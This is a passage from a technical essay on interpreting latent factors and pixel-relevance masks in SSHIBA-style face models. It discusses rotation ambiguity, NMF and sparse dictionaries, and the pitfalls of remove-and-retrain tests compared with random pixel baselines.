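| Mouth pixel | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Label: smiling | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
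| Factor values in one photograph | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

With the original factors, the eye pixel is 2 × 1 = 2 above its average, the mouth pixel is 2 × 2 = 4 above, and the score for smiling is 2. With the new factors, the eye pixel is 1.41 × 2.12 − 1.41 × 0.71 = 2 above its average, the mouth pixel is again 4 above, and the score is again 2. The two sets of factors give matching values for every photograph.

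The latent images, however, differ. One pair shows eyes alone and a mouth alone. The other pair shows a face with both features bright, and a contrast between bright eyes and a dark mouth. A viewer would say from the first pair that the model detects smiles from the mouth, and from the second that it compares the mouth with the eyes. The contributions to the score also change, from 0 and 2 to 1.5 and 0.5.

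Mathematicians call such an exchange a rotation. If R is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the model can replace z by Rz, W by WRᵀ and V by VRᵀ. The reconstruction Wz and the scores Vz stay the same because RᵀR is the identity. The prediction coefficients B and the covariances WVᵀ between pixels and labels also stay the same, so pictures of either don't depend on the choice of R. With 39 factors, a rotation has 39 × 38/2 = 741 free angles.

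Qoku and Buettner (2023) note in *Encoding Domain Knowledge in Multi-view Latent Variable Models* that different solutions of a factor model can have identical likelihoods, and that one can't directly compare factors from separate training runs unless the model has further constraints. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish the solutions either, because they all make the same predictions.

This makes factor counts hard to interpret. A label's score depends on only one direction in the space of factors, given by the label's loadings, so for any one score, some rotation would put all of that dependence into a single factor. In the example, smiling needs one factor before the exchange and two after it. The counts of five factors for ventricle volume and 15 for ADAS13 therefore depend partly on how the model happened to align its factors, and are weak evidence about which output is harder to predict.

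Similarly, only the differences between the seven scores affect which name the model chooses, so at most six directions in factor space can influence it, however many factors the model keeps. The prediction depends on those directions as a group, so dividing them into a "Bush face" and a "Chavez face" requires some further principle.

### Which rotation does ARD prefer?

SSHIBA's ARD prior gives it a way to choose among rotations of the latent factors. Each factor has its own precision, and the prior favors solutions in which some factors have large loadings and others have small ones.

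To see how strong this preference is, hold every γ at 1 and let each α take its best value. Let S_k be the sum of squared loadings of factor k over D pixels. Apart from a constant, the log prior density of the loadings is then

−(D/2) Σ_k ln S_k

A rotation leaves the sum of the S_k unchanged but can change their product, and the prior favours the smallest product. By Hadamard's inequality, the product is smallest when the factors' loading columns are perpendicular to one another.

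In the example of eyes and mouth, S is 4 for each factor both before and after the exchange, so the products are equal and the prior density is the same. If the eye loading were 3 and the mouth loading 1, the products would be 9 × 1 = 9 for separate features and 5 × 5 = 25 for the sum and difference. With 2,400 pixels divided equally between eyes and mouth, the log density would be higher for separate features by 1,200 × ln(25/9), or about 1,230, which would be enough for ARD to select them.

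But it can also settle on the wrong factors. Suppose that the eye factor and the mouth factor both brighten the cheek between them.

| | Eyes | Mouth | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye pixel | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cheek pixel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Mouth pixel | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The product is 4 for the factors that generated the data and 3 for their sum and difference. With 800 pixels in each region, the preference for the sum and difference is 1,200 × ln(4/3), or about 345. ARD would replace two overlapping parts with one pattern for the whole face and one contrast.

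SSHIBA has a second view, which adds a similar term for the labels. If some rotation would free a factor of label loadings altogether, the label term rewards it, and this is how the model separates shared factors from those that only describe pixels. But the label term has a weight of 7/2 in the naming task, compared with 2,400/2 for the pixels. Reducing a factor's summed squared label loadings a thousandfold gains 3.5 × ln(1,000), or about 24, which is much less than the pixel term can gain in the examples above. When the two views favour different rotations, the pixels mostly decide what the latent faces look like. (In a full run γ changes too, which alters the numbers but not the relative size of the two views.)

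According to a result that Qoku and Buettner cite, the factors are fully determined if every factor has at least two features that depend on it alone. Faces are unlikely to meet this condition, because a single factor that affects every pixel, such as overall brightness, leaves no pixel that depends on any other factor alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still have a unique solution.

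Their own model, MuVI, adds outside knowledge instead. In genetics, databases list which genes act together in a known process. MuVI assigns each factor one of these lists and shrinks the factor's loadings on genes outside the list, though a gene outside it can keep a large loading if the data strongly support it. For faces, a researcher could supply lists of eye pixels and mouth pixels. The latent images would then have names, but the names would partly reflect the researcher's assumptions, and someone would still have to check the label loadings.

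We cannot determine a factor's sign from any amount of data. If we multiply a factor's values, pixel loadings and label loadings all by −1, every product of a value and a loading stays the same, and the normal priors are symmetric around zero. But the latent image becomes its photographic negative, so whether a viewer recognises Bush may depend on which sign the training run happened to reach.

Multiplying the latent image by the label loading v_lk removes this ambiguity, because the resulting picture is the same for either sign. Its light pixels are those that this factor makes brighter when it raises the score. For a pair of people, the multiplier would be the difference between their loadings. Adding these pictures over all factors gives the covariance between each pixel and the score, which doesn't depend on the rotation either.

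### Looking for parts of faces

SSHIBA's loadings and factors can be positive or negative, and the model does not require latent images to show separate parts of a face. Other methods restrict the factors in ways that might produce such images.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular patterns that explain as much variance as possible. On the cheek example, it gives the same sum and difference that ARD favors. On photographs of faces, it produces "eigenfaces", which look like ghostly whole faces with light and dark regions. Researchers sometimes rotate the components afterwards so that each has a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes the components easier to interpret and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

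Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires all loadings and factor values to be zero or positive, so the model can only add patterns together. This fixes the signs and rules out the contrast between eyes and mouth, since the mouth would need a negative loading. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied NMF to 2,429 face images of 19 by 19 pixels and obtained localised patterns that resembled eyes, noses and mouths, whereas PCA gave whole faces.

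Still, a model that can only add parts, not subtract them, won't necessarily find the right ones. In the cheek example, suppose the eye factor e and the mouth factor m are positive amounts. A photograph then has an eye pixel of e, a cheek pixel of e + m and a mouth pixel of m. If e is at least as large as m in every photograph, the model can also describe the data exactly with an eye pattern (1, 1, 0) in the amount e − m and a whole-face pattern (1, 2, 1) in the amount m. Only a photograph in which m is larger than e would rule out this alternative, because e − m would be negative.

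In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden set out conditions that prevent such alternatives, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*. They consider images made of parts that can each take several positions, and prove that NMF recovers the parts, up to their order and scale, under three conditions:

- Each image is a sum of non-negative parts.
- Each part in each position has some pixel that no other part or position lights up.
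- The collection contains every combination of positions.

The test images showed a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb had four possible positions, giving 4⁴ = 256 images. NMF found the limbs, but traces of the torso appeared with them. Because the torso never moves, one can add it to all four positions of the left arm, for example, and each image will still contain exactly one torso, since it contains exactly one of those positions.

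Photographs of faces violate these conditions more severely. Every face has a nose, a mouth always appears with a chin, and shadows from one feature fall on another. Alignment also matters. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004), Patrik Hoyer showed that NMF learns localised parts from Lee and Seung's images but whole-face patterns from the Olivetti photographs, one of the collections later used for KSSHIBA. Hoyer obtained parts from the Olivetti photographs by explicitly requiring each pattern to be sparse.

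Sparse dictionary learning represents each image with a few patterns, called atoms, from a larger set. It minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute factor values, while limiting the length of each atom. A rotation changes this penalty. In a photograph with e = 0 and m = 2, the penalty is proportional to 2 for separate features and to 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 for the sum and difference, so it is lower for separate features. With e = 1 and m = 2, the values are 3 and 2.83, so it is lower for the sum and difference. The method thus finds parts if they tend to occur separately, which Donoho and Stodden's third condition also requires. It can still produce atoms that cover the whole face, because the penalty limits how many atoms an image uses, not how many pixels an atom covers.

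| Method | Restriction | Fixes the rotation? | Typical patterns on faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | Perpendicular patterns, ordered by variance | Yes, unless variances tie | Whole faces with light and dark regions |
| NMF | No negative values | Only under further conditions | Parts if the images suit it, otherwise whole faces |
| Sparse dictionary | Few atoms per image | Often, if the atoms occur separately | Depends on the penalty and number of atoms |
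| SSHIBA | A precision for each factor and pixel | Partly | Blurred whole faces |

A unique solution is not necessarily meaningful. PCA almost always gives a unique solution, but in the cheek example that solution is not the pair of factors that generated the data.

The regions that Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues saw in the attribute model's latent faces are therefore hard to interpret. Eyes and foreheads may stand out because attributes depend on them, or because brightness varies a lot there, as it does when hair covers some foreheads and not others.

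### Would another run learn the same factors?

Researchers now commonly use sparse dictionaries to study large neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a few active features at a time. Each feature has a column of output weights, which plays the same role as a column of W. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name it, much as one might name a latent face.

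In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested how much these features depend on chance in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features varied with the seed in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, even when both were equally sparse. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's activity but not a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

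The 30% figure doesn't apply to SSHIBA. These autoencoders have many more features than the layer has dimensions, so there are more ways to divide the same activity, whereas SSHIBA has far fewer factors than pixels. The result still shows that most individual features can depend on the starting point even with a sparsity penalty, which ought to favour one alignment over another. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues showed the latent faces from only the best of their ten runs. If a Bush face appeared in just one run, it would be hard to treat it as a property of the data.

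Two runs can also have different latent faces but the same WWᵀ, the matrix of pixel covariances that the factors explain. This happens when the faces differ only by a rotation. Comparing these matrices shows whether the runs learned the same overall structure. Checking whether they also divided it in the same way requires comparing the faces one by one, after allowing for differences in order and sign.

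Thomas Fel and colleagues found similar instability in autoencoders for vision models, where training on similar data could give sharply different dictionaries. To reduce it, their *Archetypal SAE*, also from 2025, requires every atom to be a weighted average of real data points, with positive weights that add up to 1. This makes the dictionary considerably more stable. A slightly relaxed version, which lets atoms move a small distance from these averages, reconstructs the data about as well as the best standard autoencoders.

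If we applied the strict version directly to face photographs, every atom would be an average of real photographs. The atoms would look like faces in every run, and some would surely look like Bush, because many of the photographs are of him. That likeness would be more reproducible than the one in SSHIBA, but it would come from the constraint and would not show how much the atom contributes to the score for his name.

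## What does retraining on the highest-ranked pixels test?

In the SSHIBA paper, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues also tested the masks by retraining the model on different shares of the most relevant pixels and measuring how well each new model classified the photographs. They conclude that about half of the pixels are enough for good results, and 40% are enough to name the seven people.

A careful test of this kind has six steps:

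1. Split the photographs into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the model on the training part and read off a relevance for every pixel.
3. Sort the pixels from most to least relevant.
4. Choose a fraction and keep only that share of the pixels, from the top of the list, in both parts. (The opposite version deletes that share and keeps the rest.)
5. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training photographs.
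6. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test photographs, then return to step 4 with another fraction.

### Is 40% of the pixels a small share?

Forty per cent of a 60-by-40 photograph is 960 pixels. Keeping every third pixel in each direction would leave only 280, a 20-by-14 thumbnail in which a familiar face may still be recognisable. Almost any 960 pixels might therefore be enough to tell seven people apart. Training the model on random sets of 960 pixels would test this, but no such baseline is mentioned in the paper's account of the experiment or the caption of its curve. Without one, the 40% figure shows that the photographs contain more pixels than the task requires, but not that the mask picked the right ones.

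The measure of success can also hide failures. The paper reports the AUC (area under the curve), which for one person is the probability that a random photograph of that person gets a higher score for their name than a random photograph of somebody else. Guessing gives 0.5. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues average the AUC over the seven people, weighted by their numbers of photographs. George W. Bush has 530 of the 1,277, so he counts for 42% of the average, and Hugo Chavez, with 71, counts for less than 6%. If deleting pixels lowered the AUC for Chavez from 0.95 to 0.55, the average would fall by only about 0.02. In another experiment, SSHIBA reached an AUC of only 0.68 on the attributes with all the pixels available, so their AUC had less room to fall toward 0.5.

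The paper gives a general split of the face data into 70% for training and 30% for testing, but doesn't say whether the mask came from the training part alone. If it came from all the photographs, the test photographs influenced which pixels were chosen.

Using the test photographs to choose the pixels can greatly inflate a new model's accuracy. Suppose that 100 photographs of two people contain 2,400 pixels of pure noise. By chance, the 24 pixels that correlate most strongly with the names will have correlations above about 0.26 in absolute value. If those pixels are chosen using all 100 photographs, the chance correlations will tend to hold in the test part too, and a new model will seem to recognise people from noise. The effect should be weaker in SSHIBA, where the names influence the mask only through the latent factors. A random split is a further weakness, because it can put photographs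 of a person from the same event in both the training and test parts.

### Deleting pixels without retraining

A test that takes less compute skips step 5 and leaves the trained model as it is. It replaces the chosen pixels with a neutral value and records how far the accuracy falls. This gives the model images unlike any it has seen, although it looks like the more direct way to find out what the model uses.

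In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, to measure how much this matters. The network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but new networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the loss of information.

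Hooker and colleagues also compared the two tests on artificial data with 16 features. Every feature contains the same random disturbance in a different proportion, plus a little noise. Four of them also contain a signal that determines the label and is about ten times weaker than the disturbance. They fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

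They treat the quick fall in accuracy as an error of the test without retraining. It is an error if the test is meant to find which features carry information about the label. But the twelve features are suppressors, and the linear model gives them weight to cancel the disturbance. Deleting a few of them without retraining spoils the cancellation, so the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the model used them. After retraining, the four informative features are enough, because they contain the disturbance in different proportions and a new model can cancel it with those four alone. In this example, retraining therefore tests whether a new model needs the deleted features, not whether the original model used them.

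SSHIBA allows a compromise that needs no retraining and no made-up pixel values, because a generative model can estimate its factors from whichever pixels are available. Take two pixels that each equal z plus separate noise with variance 0.25, and a label score equal to z. With both pixels, the estimate of z has an error variance of 0.111. If we replace the second pixel with its average without marking it as missing, the model treats the average as a real measurement, and the error variance rises to 0.358. If we drop the pixel from the formula for ẑ instead, the error variance is 0.2, the lowest possible with one such pixel. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues tested SSHIBA with missing values on other datasets, but didn't use this approach to check the face masks.

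### Remove and retrain, keep and retrain

Hooker and colleagues called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In the opposite test, keep and retrain (KAR), the new network gets only the highest-ranked pixels. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply in ROAR and change little in KAR.

They applied both tests to ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (species of birds), with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed or kept. In each condition they trained five new networks and averaged the accuracies. The pixel rankings differ from image to image, unlike a relevance mask. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for a random ranking and three of the 18 methods they tested. VarGrad adds noise to an image many times and measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies.

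| Dataset and test | All pixels | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | VarGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, top 90% removed | 76.7 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet, top 10% kept | 76.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 70.4 | 53.4 |
| Food 101, top 90% removed | 84.5 | 68.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 15.7 |
| Food 101, top 10% kept | 84.5 | 68.1 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| Birdsnap, top 90% removed | 66.7 | 38.1 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 9.2 |
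| Birdsnap, top 10% kept | 66.7 | 37.2 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 55.0 |

In the removal test, gradients and integrated gradients do worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, because removing their top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy less than removing randomly chosen ones. VarGrad does far better than random. The paper is known for the result that many popular methods identify important pixels no better than chance.

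In the rows for kept pixels, integrated gradients beat the random ranking everywhere, while VarGrad falls ten points below the random ranking on ImageNet. A method can therefore be the best in one test and the worst in the other.

The random column is directly relevant to the SSHIBA curve. Networks that kept a random half of the pixels reached 69.2% on ImageNet and 76.0% on Food 101, about nine tenths of the accuracy with all pixels. On Birdsnap, where the classes differ in small details, they reached 51.3%, about three quarters of the accuracy with all pixels. We should therefore expect good results on many image tasks with half of the pixels, even without ranking them.

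Researchers disagree about which version to trust. Hooker and colleagues consider KAR the weaker test because most methods score within a narrow range on it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prefer keeping pixels. They argue that removing pixels works as a test only if the ranking contains every pixel relevant to the task. The original network may have overlooked or not needed some of these pixels. The new network can then learn from the ones that remain, so an explanation that correctly describes the original network would get a poor score.

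Cai and colleagues also found a problem with negative scores. In a photograph of a wolf, fur may count more strongly for "husky" than for "wolf" and so get a negative score for "wolf", although it still helps to tell wolves from cars. If the test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, the fur stays. In one example with integrated gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, keeping the top pixels gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than removing them. When they ranked pixels by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, removal worked as intended, and accuracy fell 6% below that for random removal.

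This problem doesn't affect relevance masks, which have no negative values, but it would affect a ranking by the prediction coefficients B. In the earlier two-sensor example, ranking by signed value would put the suppressor last, although the model relies on it heavily.

Both sides have a point. Photographs are so redundant that almost any ranking keeps enough information to pass a lenient keep test, and a correct ranking can fail the removal test if similar pixels remain.

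### Why retraining doesn't measure use

Suppose two pixels are identical, both equal to z plus the same noise with variance 0.25, and the label score is z. A sparse model has learned to predict the score as 0.8 times pixel 1 and to ignore pixel 2. The table shows the error variance when only some of the pixels are available. When a pixel is missing, the original model is given that pixel's average value instead.

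| Pixels available | Original model | Retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pixel 1 only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pixel 2 only | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The second column shows that the original model depends entirely on pixel 1. The retrained model performs equally well with either pixel, so no retraining test can show which one the original model used. A mask that marked pixel 2 would score the same as one that marked pixel 1.

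Researchers who use retraining often say this themselves. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, retrain because they want to know how important the removed features are to prediction, not how much one trained model relies on them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse retraining tests through the mutual information between the remaining image and the label, which is a measure of how much one tells us about the other. They use it as a stand-in for the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. (They also show that a per-image mask can reveal the label through its shape, which a mask shared by all images cannot do.)

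Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can get a better score even as it loses all information about the model. In their example, two pixels are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first pixel. One explanation ranks the first pixel highest for some models and the second highest for others. When it picks the second, removing that pixel leaves the informative one in place, so accuracy stays high after retraining. Another explanation ranks the first pixel highest for every model. It contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label.

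For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend first deleting the inputs that the model is known to ignore, then retraining. In the example with two copies, pixel 2 would be deleted at the start, so removing pixel 1 would raise the error variance to 1. This precaution is hard to apply to SSHIBA because it never switches a pixel off completely.

Retraining only part of the model is another way to stay closer to the original. Cai and colleagues freeze the network's hidden layers and adjust only the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The nearest equivalent in SSHIBA would hold the pixel loadings W fixed and relearn only the label loadings V.

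Despite these limits, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such explanations, calls retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images. The guide's definition of the test also includes a random mask of equal size, which the SSHIBA experiment lacks.

### How hard is it to beat random selection?

Two recent studies compared feature selection with random choice on many datasets, and random choice did very well in both. In *Worse than Random*, Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2027) tested eight unsupervised methods, which rank features without using the labels. Their 23 datasets include Yale, warpAR10P and ORL (another name for Olivetti), three of the four collections for which KSSHIBA has a mask.

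For each dataset they drew 100 random rankings and trained classifiers on the top features of every ranking, once with 5% to 100% of the features and once with 0.5% to 10%. They used five types of classifier and also tried to recover the classes by clustering. To compare a method with the random rankings, they computed

Z = (the method's score − mean random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

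A Z of −3 means that the method scored three standard deviations below the average random ranking.

Over all 23 datasets, no method was significantly better than random selection with any of the five classifiers, or for clustering. In individual cases, a method scored more than two standard deviations below the random mean 34% of the time and more than two above it 21% of the time.

On all seven image datasets, classifiers did worse with the highest-variance pixels than with random ones. Two other simple methods, based on correlations and on preserving local neighbourhoods, also did worse than random selection on most of the seven, usually by more than five standard deviations. Rajabinasab and colleagues think these methods pick many neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information, while a random selection spreads over the whole image.

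Random selection does badly when only a few features matter. On the artificial dataset Madelon, which has a small number of relevant features among many useless ones, two of the simple methods clearly beat it. Single random draws are also unreliable when they contain few features. With at most 10% of the features, the best and worst of the 100 random rankings could differ by up to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

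Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) trained random forests, a standard type of classifier, on 30 datasets, most of which record gene activity. They used random subsets of 1 to 2,000 features and repeated the training 20 times for each size. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* reports an even stronger result, that small random subsets match or outperform the full set of features on 28 of the 30 datasets.

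The paper's own table supports a more cautious claim. In it, random subsets match or surpass the AUC with all features on 15 datasets, and only come within 2% or 5% of it on 13. They fail on the remaining two, but the table and the text differ on which two. Both include Dexter, a collection of news texts. The table's other failure is Madelon, while the text names Dorothea, a dataset on drug activity that the table lists as a match. Rajabinasab and colleagues also found random selection weak on Madelon, which supports the table on that dataset but doesn't settle what happened with Dorothea.

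Doing as well as all the features is also an easy test to pass. If 20,000 genes are highly redundant, a few hundred will do about as well as all of them, but a good selection might need only 50. Neekhra and colleagues compared random subsets with published selections in six cases, and the two were the same size in five of them.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy, published selection | Accuracy, random subset |
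| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer (TCGA) | 50 | 95.6% | 87.2% |
| Leukaemia | 35 | 86% | 79% |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 99.4% | 86% |
| Lung tissue (GSE4115) | 5 | 67.9% | 58.6% |

The published selection was more accurate every time, by 7 to 13 percentage points. Random features matched it only when Neekhra and colleagues combined several models, each with its own random subset, and such a combination uses many more features than the published selection. The accuracies of the published selections come from other papers, which may have split the data differently. The study gives good evidence that many different sets of genes can predict a disease, but its figures don't support the claim that a selected set is no better than an arbitrary one of the same size.

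### Do these results apply to SSHIBA's mask?

Rajabinasab and colleagues did not test SSHIBA, which learns from labels. None of their eight methods does, though three use the number of classes. Labels can make a large difference. For example, *Set Based Stochastic Subsampling* (2020) describes a selector that learns from labels which pixels to keep. On photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the paper reports a mean AUC of 0.909 with only 500 of 38,804 pixels, which was 99.3% of the full-image result and significantly better than random selection.

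*Optimal Sensor Placement and Enhanced Sparsity for Classification* (Brunton et al., 2013) chooses one set of pixels for all images, as a relevance mask does. The method first reduces the training images to a few principal components and finds the direction in that space that best separates the classes. It then searches for the fewest pixels that reproduce this direction exactly. For two classes, it needs at most as many pixels as there are components. On new images, a classifier that uses only these pixels does about as well as one that uses the full image.

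Brunton and colleagues choose the pixels as a set, so a pixel that repeats another adds nothing and tends to drop out. A relevance mask gives each pixel a value without accounting for what the other selected pixels already provide. Taking the lightest 10% of a mask is therefore a poor way to find a small set that predicts well, even if every value in the mask is correct.

SSHIBA's mask may also resemble the unsupervised methods more than its use of labels suggests. The 2,400 pixels can easily influence the mask more than the seven names do, and pixels with high variance tend to look light in it. Ranking by variance is the method that did worse than random selection on all seven image datasets. This is some reason to expect that SSHIBA's lightest pixels would also do worse than random selection, but only a direct test on the face photographs could show whether they do.

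### Can a mask lose to random pixels and still be right?

A defender of the masks could reply that a mask isn't meant to find the smallest useful set of pixels. If a model uses a patch of neighbouring pixels, a correct mask should highlight the whole patch, even though most of it is redundant.

A small example shows that the reply is sound. Pixels 1 and 2 are both equal to z₁, pixels 3 and 4 are both equal to z₂, and the two factors are independent with variance 1. The label score is 2z₁ + z₂, and the model computes it as

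pixel 1 + pixel 2 + 0.5 × pixel 3 + 0.5 × pixel 4

The model uses pixels 1 and 2 most strongly, so they rank first. A new model that gets only these two can recover z₁ but not z₂, so its error variance is 1. Of the six possible pairs of pixels, four contain one pixel of each kind and allow a perfect prediction, and the pair of pixels 3 and 4 gives an error variance of 4. The average over all six is (1 + 4)/6 = 0.83. The top two pixels in a perfectly correct ranking by use therefore give a slightly larger error than a random pair does on average, and a larger error than four of the six pairs.

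The same ranking does very well in the removal test, where removing pixels 1 and 2 leaves an error variance of 4, compared with 0.83 for a random pair. On ImageNet, VarGrad likewise beat random selection by a wide margin in the removal test but lost to it in the keep test. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove pixels spread more widely over the image.

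But the shape of the deleted region alone can produce the same advantage. Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same area from photographs of 200 bird species, without using the model to choose the pixels. They then trained new networks on the resulting images.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
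| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A random rectangle would count as an excellent explanation under the usual reading of ROAR, because deleting a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, while scattered deletions leave almost every missing pixel with an intact neighbour.

Smoothing a map has a similar effect. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to the maps from several explanation methods and retrained the networks on the results. One filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76, and lower accuracy counts as an improvement in ROAR. Neither filter uses the model, so neither can add information about it.

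A face mask that is light in whole regions will therefore tend to look better than it should in a removal test and worse than it should in a keep test, if the comparison is with scattered pixels. Redundancy can explain a loss to scattered pixels in the keep test, but we can also compare the light region with other regions of the same size and shape. If the light region is special, it should beat them, and redundancy would not explain a loss.

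### A sound protocol

Repeating the SSHIBA experiment with better controls would take only moderate effort, since the model is small and the photographs are public.

1. Set aside the test photographs before learning the mask. All photographs of a person from one event should go into the same part.
2. Learn the mask from the training photographs alone.
3. Choose several fractions in advance, including small ones such as 5% and 10%, where the choice of pixels matters most.
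4. At each fraction, take the lightest pixels of the mask and, as a reversed ranking, the darkest ones.
5. Draw 100 random sets of scattered pixels of the same size.
6. Make 100 spatially matched sets by shifting the mask up, down and sideways by random amounts, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. This keeps the shape of the light regions but changes their position.
7. Train a new model on each set, with the same settings and the same number of restarts, and measure its accuracy on the test photographs, separately for each person.
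8. Compute Z against the scattered sets and against the shifted ones, and repeat everything with several splits of the data.

The reversed ranking also covers the removal test. With a shared mask, removing the lightest 10% of the pixels is the same as keeping the darkest 90%, so the two tests don't need separate runs if the fractions are chosen in pairs that add up to 100%.

When faces are aligned, shifting a mask can move a light region from the face onto the background. Outperforming the pixels chosen by such a mask shows only that the face is more informative than the background. It would be fairer to discard shifts that put much of the region outside the face. Ranking pixels by variance would be another useful control, since it would show whether the mask adds anything beyond contrast alone.

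The test set for the naming task would contain about 380 photographs. An accuracy of 90% on that many has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a single split isn't enough. The Z-score assumes that the random sets' scores are roughly normally distributed. Counting how many of the 100 random sets do at least as well as the mask avoids that assumption.

The following accuracies for naming the seven people are invented to show how to read the results. With all pixels, the model reaches 92%.

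| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Compared with | Mean | Standard deviation | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightest 40% | 90% | Scattered 40% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Lightest 10% | 78% | Scattered 10% | 84% | 2 | −3 |
| Lightest 10% | 78% | Shifted masks, 10% | 70% | 4 | +2 |
| Darkest 90% | 88% | Scattered 90% | 91% | 1 | −3 |

In this invented case, the first row shows that 40% of the pixels give almost the same accuracy as all of them. This isn't evidence in favour of the mask, because random pixels do equally well. The lightest 10% give clearly lower accuracy than scattered pixels, perhaps because they are neighbours with much the same content. But they give higher accuracy than most regions of the same shape, and removing them lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does. The mask would therefore have found a compact area that is unusually informative about the seven names.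 To learn whether the original model used that area, one would still have to look at the differences between the rows of its prediction coefficients B.

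## What changes when each image has its own mask?

Unlike a relevance mask, a per-image mask can show that a model recognised one person by the hairline and another by the glasses. Researchers either search for a mask that suits a trained classifier, or train a second network, called a selector, that produces a mask for any image in a single pass. Either way, the choice of pixels can depend on the image's label, so that choice may reveal the label.

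### Searching for a mask

The search starts with a trained classifier and one image. It multiplies each pixel by a mask value between 0 and 1, and adjusts these values until a limited set of pixels is enough for the classifier to give a chosen label. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, did this for a network that diagnoses retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from images of the blood vessels in the retina. For an image X with label y, SSplain looks for the mask M that minimises

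loss(f(X ⊙ M), y) + λ TV(M), with at most α non-zero values in M

Here f is the classifier, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the loss is high when the classifier gives y a low probability. The limit α makes the mask sparse. TV is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. Keeping it low favours connected regions, since a 2-by-2 block of ones surrounded by zeros has a total variation of 8, while four isolated ones have 16.

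Gradient descent can't handle a limit on a count, so SSplain keeps a separate copy of the mask for each constraint. In every round it improves the mask by gradient descent, keeps only the α largest values in one copy, clips the other copy to the range from 0 to 1, and pulls the copies closer together. Sunger and colleagues ran 50 rounds per image and set α to half the number of non-black pixels in the image.

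Extremal perturbations, an older method that Ruth Fong and colleagues published in 2019, also fixes the area of the mask and smooths it with a Gaussian blur. Sunger and colleagues found that its masks broke up the vessels, while SSplain's followed them. Part of this difference comes from SSplain's design, which allows non-zero values only on vessels and starts the search from the vessels' own brightness. But SSplain's masks changed when Sunger and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so they also depend on what the classifier has learned.

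In the main experiments, y is the doctors' diagnosis, even when the classifier disagrees. For a misclassified image, the mask therefore shows which pixels would support the correct diagnosis, not why the classifier got it wrong. The search for a mask can also create evidence by hiding pixels. For example, hiding the left-hand arcs of a handwritten 8 leaves a 3, so a search for a mask that supports "3" may well find one.

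### A private code between two networks

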